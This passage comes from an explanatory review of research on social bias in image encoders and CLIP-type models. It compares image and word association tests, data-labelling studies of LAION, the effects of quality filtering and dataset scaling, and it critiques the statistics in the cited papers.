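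The paper also lists each group's closest word in a category, but every group has a closest word even if none is close. For example, women's closest word in the crime and justice category is "abnormal", but its score is 0.02, which is practically no association.

The most widely applicable finding is that a version of CLIP that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias had the least gender bias of the four models but the most race bias. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that removing one bias can strengthen another. Some of the difference could arise because the altered model cuts pictures into smaller patches than the original CLIP they compared it with. Still, anyone who reduces one bias should measure the others again afterwards.

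Hamidieh and colleagues attribute these associations entirely to the model's own bias, because FairFace pictures show only a face. But faces in everyday photographs also differ in expression, lighting and angle, which might explain some of the associations.

### Changing one facial trait at a time

Hausladen and colleagues dealt with this by using synthetic faces to test gender, race and age. They started with 100 random faces from an image generator and turned each into six versions: an Asian, a Black and a White woman, and an Asian, a Black and a White man. The six share their clothing, background and proportions as far as possible. The researchers then made 29 variations of each version, changing only age, smile, lighting or head position, which brought the total to 18,000 pictures. Nine people rated every picture for each trait to check that the changes had worked.

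For the text, they used adjectives that psychologists have developed to describe how people judge strangers, covering warmth, competence, status ("agency"), political and religious outlook ("beliefs") and trustworthiness ("communion"). They measured how much an adjective w changes the similarity between a picture i and a prompt:

Δ(i, w) = mean over prompts of [cos(i, prompt with w) − cos(i, prompt without w)]

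The subtraction is necessary because even "a photo of a person" was closest to Asian women and furthest from Black men.

To compare the traits, they repeatedly sampled pairs of pictures that differed in only one trait and recorded the difference between their scores. Scores differed more between two random faces of the same race and gender than between two versions of one face that differed in any of the varied traits, including race and gender. Smiling affected the scores more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. Overall, the social traits and the incidental ones had effects of similar size.

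This ranking depends partly on how large a change counts as one step. Going from a frown to a broad smile is a big change, and some of the lighting came from below, which is rare in photographs. But the comparison still shows that a modest race or gender gap in uncontrolled photographs could come from one group smiling more.

Lighting and head position raised or lowered the scores for positive and negative words together, with average correlations of 0.93 and 0.79, so a test that subtracts one set of words from its opposite will cancel much of their effect. Smiling pushed the scores for high and low status in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.99), so subtraction would increase its effect. Testers should therefore match facial expressions first, and be careful about lighting if they score only a single word.

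CLIP's results stood out most for Black women, who received the lowest competence scores of the six groups when they frowned and the highest when they smiled broadly. Averaging over all expressions would hide this difference. Their competence scores also fell most steeply with age.

Hausladen and colleagues repeated the age analysis on two collections of real photographs, FairFace and UTKFace, and did not find the distinctive pattern for Black women. They attribute this to uncontrolled expressions and lighting in the photographs. Another possible cause is the image generator, which may age Black women's faces less realistically than others. The synthetic pictures also differ in their backgrounds, which are lightest for Asian faces and darkest for White ones.

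The table gives the average d over their word lists, and the race gaps are about as large in the real photographs as in the synthetic ones. Their claim that demographic biases were no longer apparent in the real photographs is therefore too strong.

| Groups compared | Synthetic faces | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Black | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Asian, Black | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
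| Asian, White | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Men, women | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.36 |

There is good evidence that this version of CLIP scores faces differently by race, because the result holds whether or not expression and lighting are controlled. The overall gender gap is small in two of the three collections. The evidence for the detailed curves for Black women is much weaker.

### Newer models

Later audits have also found that CLIP-type models associate gender and race with jobs, crime and character. *A comprehensive social bias audit of contrastive vision–language models* (Zahraa Al Sahili, Ioannis Patras and Matthew Purver, 2025) compared gender and race bias in CLIP and OpenCLIP. A larger encoder had less gender bias in CLIP, but more gender and race bias in OpenCLIP. A buyer therefore can't assume that a bigger model is fairer. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*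 (2026) also concludes that making models larger isn't enough to reduce bias.

Adding languages doesn't seem to reduce bias either. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tested multilingual CLIP models for gender and race bias and found more gender bias than in their English-only counterparts.

The evidence is strongest for job stereotypes. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) extends So-B-IT's combined race and gender results to health care. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) compared faces with phrases about occupations and activities. They also swapped the gender labels at random to see how much association would arise by chance. This is a sensible check, but like random regrouping in the iEAT, it can't detect other differences between the pictures, such as the women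 smiling more than the men.

In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues found human-like biases in how CLIP models associate faces with character traits, across three families and 43 models in all.

The more specific results rest on less evidence. The percentages for mixed-race faces and the extreme scores for Black women both come from one small version of the original CLIP, and the three models in the "American" study date from 2021 and early 2022. No one appears to have published a repeat of any of these three studies on an image-text model released in 2025 or 2026.

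## Comparing image results with language results

The iEAT uses the same formulas as the WEAT, but that is not enough to conclude from their results that image models are more or less biased than language models. A fair comparison should also use the same groups and ideas, similar test material, and training data from similar sources. The published tests mostly compare the same groups and ideas, but their test material and training data differ a great deal.

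In the career test, the WEAT represents men and women with first names, such as John and Amy, whereas Steed and Caliskan's iEAT uses photographs they found under general words such as "man" and "father". For race and age, the WEAT again uses names and the iEAT uses faces. The valence material differs even more because "freedom" and "honest" can't be photographed. Of the 22 words behind the iEAT's valence pictures, only seven, including "rainbow" and "jail", also appear in the WEAT's lists for flowers and insects.

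GloVe learned from general web text, while iGPT and SimCLRv2 learned from ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from Flickr and were meant for recognising objects. If an image model lacks a bias that GloVe has, the reason may be that ImageNet contained too few relevant pictures of people.

Even with perfectly matched material, the sizes of d would not be comparable. If the gap between two groups is 0.03 in both a word model and an image model, and the names' scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, d for the word model is 1.5. Photographs also differ in pose, lighting and clothing, so their scores may have a standard deviation of 0.06, which would make d only 0.5. It is therefore safest to compare the direction of the bias.

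### The five matching tests

Five biases appear in both studies. The WEAT results below, from Caliskan and colleagues, all have p values of 0.01 or lower. A positive d means the bias is in the same direction as in people.

| Test | Words per target | WEAT, d | Pictures per target | iGPT, d (p) | SimCLRv2, d (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (below 0.001) |
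| Men, women; career, family | 8 | 1.81 | 40 | 0.62 (below 0.01) | 0.74 (below 0.001) |
| Men, women; science, arts | 8 | 1.24 | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| European Americans, African Americans; pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |
| Young, old; pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.21 | 6 | 0.42 (0.24) | 0.59 (0.16) |

The science tests differ in one further way. In the WEAT, the science and arts words are the targets and the male and female words are the attributes, while the iEAT has them the other way round. This does not affect the direction, because both arrangements give the same gap:

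gap = cos(men, science) − cos(men, arts) − cos(women, science) + cos(women, arts)

Each term here is an average over all pairs of items. Only d and p change, because the standard deviation and the shuffling apply to different items.

Steed and Caliskan write that their image models show four of the five human biases already found in language, but they don't list the four. Their main results support only three: flowers, career and science. The race and age effects were not significant in either model, and the race effect was the opposite of what was expected in both.

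The fourth bias is probably race, measured with a different test. In their introduction, Steed and Caliskan count the four among the eight tests that replicated, and only the skin-tone test among those eight resembles the WEAT's race test. Its effect was significant in iGPT (d = 1.26) but slightly negative in SimCLRv2. They may instead have meant their later test with 40 pictures per group (d = 1.16 in iGPT), although that is not one of the eight. An untrained network produced effects of similar size on both sets of pictures, so neither test convincingly replaces the one that failed.

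Three of five is therefore the fairer count, though it includes any bias that appeared in either model. If both models must show the bias, only flowers and career remain at the study's threshold of 0.1, and only career remains at 0.05. Even the career effect appeared in an untrained network.

The two failed tests had only six pictures per target, so the failures may reflect small samples instead of a difference between images and language. Seven of the ten image results point the same way as the WEAT, but this is weak evidence of a real similarity, because chance alone would produce at least seven matches about one time in six. The two models also used the same pictures, which weakens the evidence further.

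### Gender in online images and online text

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *Online images amplify gender bias*, counting faces in online pictures instead of using image encoders. They began with 3,495 English terms for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google Images results for each term and hired 6,392 people to label the gender of the faces, with three people labelling each face. A term's score runs from −1, when all the faces are women's, to 1, when all are men's.

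For text, they used word2vec embeddings trained on more than 100 billion words of Google News. They scored each term by how much closer it was to five male words, such as "man" and "he", than to five female words. The embeddings covered 2,986 of the terms.

The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.5, so roles that leaned male or female in images tended to lean the same way in text. But images leaned further toward men, with an average score of 0.14 compared with 0.03 for text. 62% of the terms leaned male in images, compared with 56% in text.

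Guilbeault and colleagues then matched 685 occupations to US labour statistics. The average score was 0.15 in images, 0.08 in the statistics and 0.00 in text, so images overstated the share of men and text understated it. Since a score of 0 means half men and half women, the images showed about 57.5% men in occupations where the real average was 54%.

The study's broader claim, that individual terms are more strongly gendered in images than in text, is harder to establish because the two scores have different units. The original text scores ran from −0.42 for "chairwoman" to 0.33 for "guy". To compare them with the image scores, Guilbeault and colleagues rescaled the female and male sides separately so that they ended at −1 and 1. A text score of 0.5 then means half as male as "guy", while an image score of 0.5 means that 75% of the faces are men. They report that the result holds under other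 rescaling methods, but no rescaling gives the two scores the same meaning.

The finding that images lean further toward men than text does is less vulnerable to this problem. The stretching multiplied male text scores by about 3 and female ones by about 2.4, which moved the text average toward men and closer to the image average.

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment that measured both media in the same way. They recruited 450 people in the United States, and 423 finished. Each participant looked up 22 occupations, drawn from a list of 54, in either Google Images or Google News, and uploaded a picture or a description of each. After each upload, they rated which gender they associated with the occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before giving the same ratings.

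Annotators marked every upload as male, female or neutral. On a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 is entirely one gender, the pictures of an occupation were on average 0.42 more gendered than the descriptions. The effect on people's beliefs was much smaller, with ratings in the image group 0.06 more gendered than in either the text group or the control group, which hardly differed from each other. The difference was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

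Participants also took an Implicit Association Test on gender and science. The image group showed more bias than the control group but did not differ significantly from the text group (p = 0.09). Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive and rely mainly on the ratings.

The study shows what kind of material is online and how it affects people, but it does not test an image encoder. Encoders learn from similar pictures, so it is reasonable to expect a similar bias in them. However, a search engine chose the study's pictures, and a training set may contain a different mix.

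Whether images are more male than text depends on the measure. The 2016 study *Women Are Seen More than Heard in Online Newspapers*, which covered articles from hundreds of outlets, found that women made up a larger share of the people pictured than of the people named in the text. This does not contradict Guilbeault and colleagues, because a newspaper can quote mostly men by name while its sentences about doctors in general mention no gender.

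Online images and language models both associate women with younger ages than men. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos and found that women appeared younger than men on every platform. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, where the true ages are known, the gap was 6.5 years. US census data show no such systematic gap in the workforce. In the language model GPT-2 Large, terms more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 terms. Eight other language models showed the same pattern.

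### Why pictures and words differ

A writer can leave out a person's gender, as in Guilbeault and colleagues' example "The doctor administered the test", but a photographer usually can't. Suppose ten articles are about ten doctors, seven of them men. If eight articles never mention gender, one identifies its doctor as a man and one identifies its doctor as a woman, the text is balanced. Photographs of the same ten doctors would show seven men and three women, which gives a score of 0.4 toward men.

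Writers are more likely to mention a trait when it is unusual, so leaving gender out does not always make text less biased. If a text says "female surgeon" but never "male surgeon", a model trained on it could associate surgeons with women more strongly than the real share of women among surgeons would justify. The WEAT's occupation results suggest that this effect is limited in GloVe, where the gender associations of job titles correlated strongly with the share of women in those jobs in labour statistics.

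Skin tone and weight are even easier to leave out of text. Almost every photograph of a person shows them, but most sentences about people mention neither, so an image encoder has far more chances than a language model to associate them with clothes, places and objects. Tests of these traits are also harder to match between images and text. Steed and Caliskan had no WEAT results on skin tone or weight to compare with their own, so a bias found only in images may be one that nobody had looked for in text.

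Language tests often have to use names to indicate race. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) lists the original IAT's 50 names for each group. The published WEAT could use only 32, because some of the African American names were too rare in the training text and the researchers removed an equal number of European American names. A rare name may have a poor embedding whichever group it is associated with, and names can also suggest age or social class. Images of faces avoid these problems but introduce differences in expression and brightness. Language and image tests can therefore give different results for race, because one measures associations with names and the other measures associations with faces.

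Human tests may have the same difficulty. Steed and Caliskan cite a conjecture by the psychologists Francesco Foroni and Tarik Bel-Bahar that IATs with pictures and IATs with words measure different mental processes. If so, even a model that perfectly imitated human associations might give different results for images and words.

### Pictures and words inside the same models

GloVe and iGPT differ in model type, training data and test material. CLIP allows a closer comparison because its image and text encoders are trained together on the same pairs of pictures and captions. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 valence tests on each of 131 CLIP-type models. The groups and valence could each be represented by pictures or text, giving four combinations. For valence, they used the 25 most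 pleasant and 25 most unpleasant pictures in OASIS, and the same number of words from a list that people had rated.

The table shows the average direction in each combination. "Expected" means that the first group was closer to pleasant material, as in people.

| Groups compared | All pictures | All text | Groups as pictures, valence as text | Groups as text, valence as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
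| Flowers, insects | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Instruments, weapons | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Women, men | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| European Americans, African Americans | Expected | Expected | Reversed | Expected |
| Young people, old people | Reversed | Expected | Reversed | Expected |

The tests without social groups agree in all four combinations, with average effects of 1.34 for flowers and 1.49 for instruments. The social results are weaker and less consistent, with averages over the same combinations of 0.36 for gender, 0.25 for race and 0.01 for age. The age average is close to zero only because text places young people closer to pleasantness and pictures place old people closer, so the results cancel out.

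Of the 3,406 results, 79% had the expected direction. This overstates the agreement on social groups, because eight of the 26 tests concern flowers or instruments. If those eight nearly always come out as expected, as their large averages suggest, the figure for the social tests is about 70%, compared with 50% by chance.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues suggest that the age results differ because older people's names are rare in the training text, while pictures carry richer information about age. The choice of pictures could also explain the difference. The faces for race and age come from the iEAT, which has only six per group. If the older people in those pictures smile more, the same few smiles could affect the results for all 131 models. This is a realistic possibility, since Hausladen and colleagues found that smiling changed CLIP's scores more than age did.

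The race result also depends on whether the test represents pleasantness with pictures or words. The same faces gave an association in the expected direction with pictures and in the opposite direction with words. Two of the 25 unpleasant pictures show a Ku Klux Klan rally. An encoder could associate those two with race, and the test would then count that association as a reaction to unpleasantness.

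These results make it hard to interpret a disagreement between the WEAT and the iEAT. If one model can produce opposite results about race or age depending on the test material, a difference between two separate models does not show that training on images removed or reversed a bias. The all-text column also can't substitute for a language model, because CLIP's text encoder was trained on captions, which are a special kind of writing.

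### Chat models that avoid biased statements

GloVe and word2vec are more than a decade old, and most people now encounter language models as chatbots. After training a chatbot on web text, developers train it further, partly to stop it from making biased statements. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that such models can pass direct tests for bias and still show bias in indirect ones.

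Companies often keep a chatbot's embeddings private, so Bai and colleagues used prompts instead of cosine similarity. The blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024) reproduces one of these prompts. The prompt contains a list of words, including "home", "wedding" and "management", and an instruction to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The models tended to link women with the home and men with the office, and "white" with positive words and "black" with negative ones. The study covered eight models and 21 stereotypes, including links between race and weapons and between gender and science.

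A question about whether women belong at home is easy to recognise as being about sexism, and further training can teach a language model to reject the sexist answer. The same training may not affect how the model sorts words under two names, because that task looks more like a puzzle.

The sorting task forces a choice, though, so it can make a slight lean look like a complete stereotype. If a model gives "Julia" a probability of 55% for the word "home" and always picks the more probable answer, it will write "Julia" every time. A model might also treat the task as a request to guess the usual stereotype, much as a person could fill in the expected answers without agreeing with them. The results show that the association is available to the model and affects its output, but not how strong it is.

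Other work finds similar patterns in what chatbots write. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, a 2025 paper on how language models divide up parental duties, describes a UNESCO report in which models linked women with "home", "family" and "children" and men with "business" and "careers". The WEAT's career test shows the same associations. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names. On average, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 fewer years of experience.

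Bias can also develop while a model is in use. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; last revised July 2026) found that language models making repeated decisions formed biases about invented groups that did not differ. No stereotype about those groups could have come from the training text, so an association test on the model's embeddings beforehand would have found no bias about them.

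The tests by Bai and colleagues and the résumé experiment used older models, so the exact results may not hold for current chatbots. The results still show that polite answers to direct questions are poor evidence that a model has no biased associations.

Comparing these results with those of a raw image encoder such as SimCLRv2 would be unfair. Nobody trained SimCLRv2 to avoid stereotypes, and its test measures small differences in similarity that users never see. A chatbot has had that training, and its test counts the words the chatbot picks when forced to choose. The extra training could make the chatbot seem less biased and the forced choice could make it seem more biased, so either result would be weak evidence about images and language.

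A language model without such extra training is a better comparison for a raw image encoder. iGPT and GPT-2 are a natural pair because they share a design, although their training data differ. For chatbots that accept pictures, a tester can give the same model the same sorting task twice, once with names and once with photographs of faces. That keeps the extra training and the scoring method the same. The tester should also report how often the model refuses each version, because a model that refuses to sort faces may still have the association.

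## Tracing bias to the training data

The usual explanation for these associations, in both language and image models, is co-occurrence. Pictures and texts show some groups in certain settings more often than others, such as women in kitchens more often than men. Training gives similar embeddings to things that often appear together. If both claims are true, pictures of women will end up closer to pictures of kitchens than pictures of men will, without anyone deliberately linking them.

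CLIP learns associations directly from captions. Each time a picture of a woman comes with a caption containing "nurse", training moves the embeddings of the picture and the caption closer together, so "nurse" moves toward pictures of women. Image-only models have no captions, but they can still link the parts of a picture. SimCLR trains on random crops, and if one crop shows a woman and the other shows the kitchen behind her, training pulls the embeddings of the two crops together.

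Counting can show whether the settings in the training data are unequal. Showing that they cause the model's bias is harder, because a model and its data could have the same bias for another reason. The best evidence comes from changing the data, retraining the model and checking whether the bias changes as predicted.

### Removing newspaper articles

Researchers have run that experiment on word embeddings. GloVe is a convenient subject because it learns from nothing except co-occurrence counts. Its training minimises

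J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Here Xᵢⱼ is a weighted count of how often word j appears near word i, and w and u are the lists of numbers that represent the two words. The terms b and c are adjustments for each word, and f gives common pairs more weight. Training makes the product of the two words' lists match the logarithm of their count as closely as possible.

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each document contributes to a WEAT score. Retraining GloVe without each of 1.4 million *New York Times* articles in turn would take far too long. Instead, they subtracted one article's counts from the co-occurrence matrix X, estimated how the embeddings of the test words would shift, and recomputed the WEAT score. The article's contribution is the original score minus the new one.

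To check the estimates, they removed sets of articles and retrained GloVe five times on the remaining text. They removed whole sets rather than single articles because scores vary between training runs on identical text. For the test linking men with science and women with the arts, the average d was 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs, which would hide the effect of a single article. Across two collections of text and two tests, the estimates predicted the retrained scores almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985).

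Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, 0.07% of the total, reversed the science result. Brunet and colleagues chose the articles using GloVe, but removing the top 10,000 also cut d from 1.35 to 0.11 in word2vec, a different kind of word embedding. Removing random sets of articles changed a score significantly in only two of 36 cases, about what chance would produce, compared with 38 of 40 for the chosen sets.

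Most of the influential articles affected the bias in ways that make sense to a human reader. For example, obituaries of male astronomers increased it, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy reduced it. But some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms. So a word can acquire a gender association through other words, and counting only direct co-occurrences would miss this.

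The experiment shows that training text causes the measured bias, but the 0.07% figure makes the bias look easier to remove than it is. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A few articles can shift a rare word's embedding a lot, and d averages over only eight words per list, so removing those articles could reverse the test result while leaving most of the links between men and science in place.

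### Early evidence from picture collections

The first evidence for images was much less direct. Brinkmann and colleagues cite an audit that used REVISE, a tool for finding bias in picture collections such as OpenImages. The audit found that women appeared more often in home or hotel scenes and men more often in industrial and construction scenes. This supports the claim about unequal settings but does not show what a model learns from them.

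Brinkmann and colleagues tested six image-only vision transformers trained on versions of ImageNet. All six placed men closer to career and women closer to family, with effect sizes (d) between 0.14 and 1.41. They also all placed Arab-Muslims closer than other people to unpleasant pictures. Because the models share these biases, Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the biases come from the training data.

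The career result only weakly supports that conclusion, because the models also shared their test pictures. An untrained network had an effect of 0.62 on the same career pictures, and only one of the six models, MoCo, clearly exceeded it. To connect bias to training data, researchers needed to count what was in a training set and compare the counts with the bias of a model trained on it.

Hamidieh and colleagues searched a large image-text dataset used to train models like CLIP and found the same stereotypes that CLIP shows. According to Girrbach and colleagues, Hamidieh's group used part of LAION-400M and inferred gender from pronouns in the captions. Many captions contain no pronoun, so this method misses most of the people in the pictures.

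### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues made their own labels for the pictures in LAION-400M, a dataset that lists the web addresses of pictures along with their captions. By September 2022, about 91% of the pictures were still available. A detection program drew 277 million boxes around people. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender was hard to recognise in them, and kept 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million pictures.

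No team could label that many people by hand, so three models that accept both pictures and text labelled samples of several million boxes. The researchers then trained one classifier for perceived gender and another for perceived race or ethnicity, mainly on the boxes where all three models agreed. On held-out boxes, the gender classifier matched the agreed labels 97.2% of the time and the race classifier 87.4%. Two people then labelled 648 pictures. On race, their agreement with the classifier was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with each other was 0.65. The race labels are therefore about as consistent as people's own judgements, which often differ.

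About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. White people account for about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. Race was unclear in more than half of the boxes.

Girrbach and colleagues then selected the pictures whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the whole dataset. A group that makes up 10% of the dataset but 15% of these pictures is over-represented by 50%.

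| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The tone of the captions differs too. Excluding neutral captions, a program that scores sentiment rated 33% of the captions for men and 21% of those for women as negative. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions of any racial or ethnic group, at 40%.

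These figures show which words appear beside which people, who may have nothing to do with a crime. A caption containing "arrest" could belong to a picture of a police officer, a lawyer or a victim. The list also includes "battery" and "assassin", which can appear in captions about phones and films. This ambiguity doesn't matter much for the co-occurrence argument, since CLIP trains on the same captions.

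The 206% figure for Middle Eastern people could also be too high because of how the race classifier was trained. The researchers found training pictures by searching captions for related countries and terms. If many of the results were news photographs of wars, the classifier may have learned to treat uniforms or rubble as signs that a person is Middle Eastern. It would then apply that label too often in exactly the pictures that have crime words in their captions. The over-representation is probably still real, given its size.

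### Predicting a model's bias from its data

Girrbach and colleagues used these labels to compare the data with the models. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of pictures showing women, counting only pictures that had the word in their caption and showed only men or only women. They then computed each category's gender score in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and fitted a straight line to predict the score from the share.

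The line explains between 57% and 71% of the variation in one CLIP model's scores, depending on the test images. It explains the most for images from LAION-400M itself and less for images from two other collections. The researchers report the same trends across 12 CLIP models.

They also tested Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. They asked two versions for up to 500 pictures of each category, kept up to 100 that showed one clearly male or female person, and counted the women. The line explained 64% of the variation for one version and 63% for the other. Both versions had trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, so the researchers had to assume the two datasets have similar contents.

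"Explains" has a narrow statistical meaning here:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual score − predicted score)² / Σ(actual score − average score)²

The numerator of the fraction measures how far the categories are from the line, and the denominator measures how far they are from the average. With an R² of 0.64, the squared errors are 36% as large as those from guessing the average for every category, so the typical error, which is the square root, is 60% as large. The line predicts well which categories lean female, but it can be far off for a single word.

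An R² of 0.64 means that a linear fit to the associations in the training data accounts for 64% of the variation in CLIP's bias between categories, not that the data cause 64% of the bias. R² would stay the same if CLIP doubled every association in its training data or moved every category toward men by the same amount, so it cannot be used to tell whether a model exaggerates its data or leans toward one gender overall.

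Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from indirect co-occurrence, which mattered in the newspaper experiment, and from effects of the training procedure. Replacing the line with a flexible curve raised R² by only one to three points, so curved relationships explain little of it. Some of it must also be noise, because words with as few as 100 captions were included, and a share based on 100 pictures has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

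Other errors could make the link look stronger than it is. When a person was mostly hidden, the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing. If it labels a mostly hidden person in a nurse's uniform as a woman, and CLIP also links such uniforms with women, the bias measured in the data will match the bias in the model partly because the labels contain the same stereotype.

Some of the bias in the training data may have come from an older model and not from the web. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) describes how LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pictures that matched their captions poorly. If CLIP gave male nurses lower match scores for "nurse" than female nurses, the filter would have removed more of the men. A model trained on the remaining pictures would still have learned the association from its data, but CLIP's filtering would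 have put some of it there.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people who aren't White. At the dataset's overall proportions, 100 people pictured with a given word would include about 28 White people but only seven Black people, too few to estimate an association reliably, and even fewer people from any other group. The crime-word figures avoid this problem by pooling 63 words, but they describe only the data, so they don't show how much of CLIP's racial bias comes from it.

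### Filtering for quality

Girrbach and colleagues compared words within a model. Ghate and colleagues instead compared models, using the valence tests they ran on 131 CLIP-type models (the tests whose results differed between pictures and words). The models came from 26 datasets and 55 architectures and ranged from 102 million to 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A regression estimated how each feature relates to d while holding the others constant:

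d = β₀ + β₁ log(parameters) + β₂ architecture + β₃ dataset + β₄ log(dataset size) + test-specific terms + error

Only the dataset had a significant effect. The table shows how much higher d was, on average, in models trained on other datasets than in models trained on the baseline, CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned pictures.

| Training data | Difference in d from CC12M |
|---|---|
| DFN | 0.61 |
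| CommonPool | 0.40 |
| Merged-2B | 0.40 |
| WebLI | 0.39 |
| DataComp | 0.36 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 0.35 |
| LAION | 0.33 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.31 |

DFN has the highest value. Its creators used a neural network to select picture-caption pairs that would make the trained model more accurate. The data for the CommonPool and DataComp models was also filtered for quality. Ghate and colleagues conclude that such filtering tends to increase bias because it doesn't account for how the data represent different groups.

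The evidence for this comes mostly from the DFN result. The other datasets differ by less than 0.1, and DataComp is barely above LAION. The baseline dataset, CC12M, has the word "person" in place of people's names, and several of the tests use names to represent groups. A model that has rarely seen a name can't associate it strongly with anything, so unfamiliar names may explain part of every gap in the table.

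A higher d doesn't always mean more bias, either. The regression pools tests of social groups with harmless tests of flowers and musical instruments, on which more accurate models tend to score higher. But the harmless tests can't explain the whole DFN result, because they make up only eight of the 26. To raise the average by 0.61 on their own, they would each need a d almost 2 higher, and 2 is about the most d can reach. Some of the social results must also have risen, but where a model favoured the group that people usually favour less, a rise in d brings it closer to neutral. The finding is a reason to test models trained on filtered data more carefully, but it doesn't show which social biases they will have.

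Removing information from the pictures also has limits. The models in the filtering part of *DataComp* (2023) were trained on pictures with blurred faces, yet they could still identify race and gender well above chance. They presumably learned to do this from hair, clothing and captions. Blurring faces is therefore better at protecting privacy than at preventing a model from linking groups with settings.

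### Larger datasets

A larger dataset might dilute stereotypes or add to them. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B, which has about two billion English captions. The rate of hateful or otherwise harmful text was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset, according to the Mozilla Foundation, where the lead researcher, Abeba Birhane, was a fellow.

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, by Birhane and colleagues, compares OpenCLIP models with the same architecture but different amounts of training data. For each neutral portrait from the Chicago Face Database, the models had to choose between "human being" and the seven non-human and crime labels from OpenAI's test of CLIP. The table gives the percentage of each group that a smaller model (ViT-B/32) and a larger one (ViT-L/14) labeled "criminal".

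| Group | Smaller model, 400M | Smaller model, 2B | Larger model, 400M | Larger model, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 | 80 | 12 | 77 |
| Latino men | 98 | 51 | 2 | 71 |
| White men | 89 | 33 | 8 | 61 |
| Asian men | 89 | 10 | 0 | 29 |
| Black women | 81 | 8 | 21 | 41 |
| Latina women | 16 | 1 | 4 | 39 |
| White women | 9 | 1 | 2 | 23 |
| Asian women | 11 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

More data reduced the use of "criminal" in the smaller model and greatly increased it in the larger one. The abstract of *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* reports a 65% rise for Black men in the larger model, but the rise was 65 percentage points, a sixfold increase.

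In the larger model, "criminal" rose by 63 points for Black men in the paper's label-by-label comparison, but "suspicious person" fell by 65. The larger dataset mainly replaced one crime-related label with another, and the share of Black men labelled "human being" hardly changed. The same is true of White men. For White women, both crime-related labels rose, by 55 points in total, while "human being" fell. This was the largest total increase in crime-related labels for any group.

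The labels are still unacceptable, and the larger model trained on two billion pairs still labelled more Black men than White men as criminals. But the experiment is poor evidence that larger datasets strengthen the link between Black men and crime in particular. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels or wording could reverse their results, and that differences in training, such as the batch size, probably played a part. The filter also changed, from a minimum similarity of 0.3 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for the larger dataset.

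A second comparison gives equally mixed results. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) measured how unevenly models apply labels about crime, warmth and status in *Data Matters Most*, a retitled version of their audit of CLIP and OpenCLIP. If 12% of one group and 8% of another receive a label, their measure is 0.5, because 12% is 50% higher than 8%. When OpenCLIP's training data grew from 400 million to two billion image-text pairs, 14 of the 24 measures in their table got worse and ten improved, although they write that every measure got worse. The clearest pattern is in racial differences in crime labels, which got worse in three of four comparisons, including both for the larger model.

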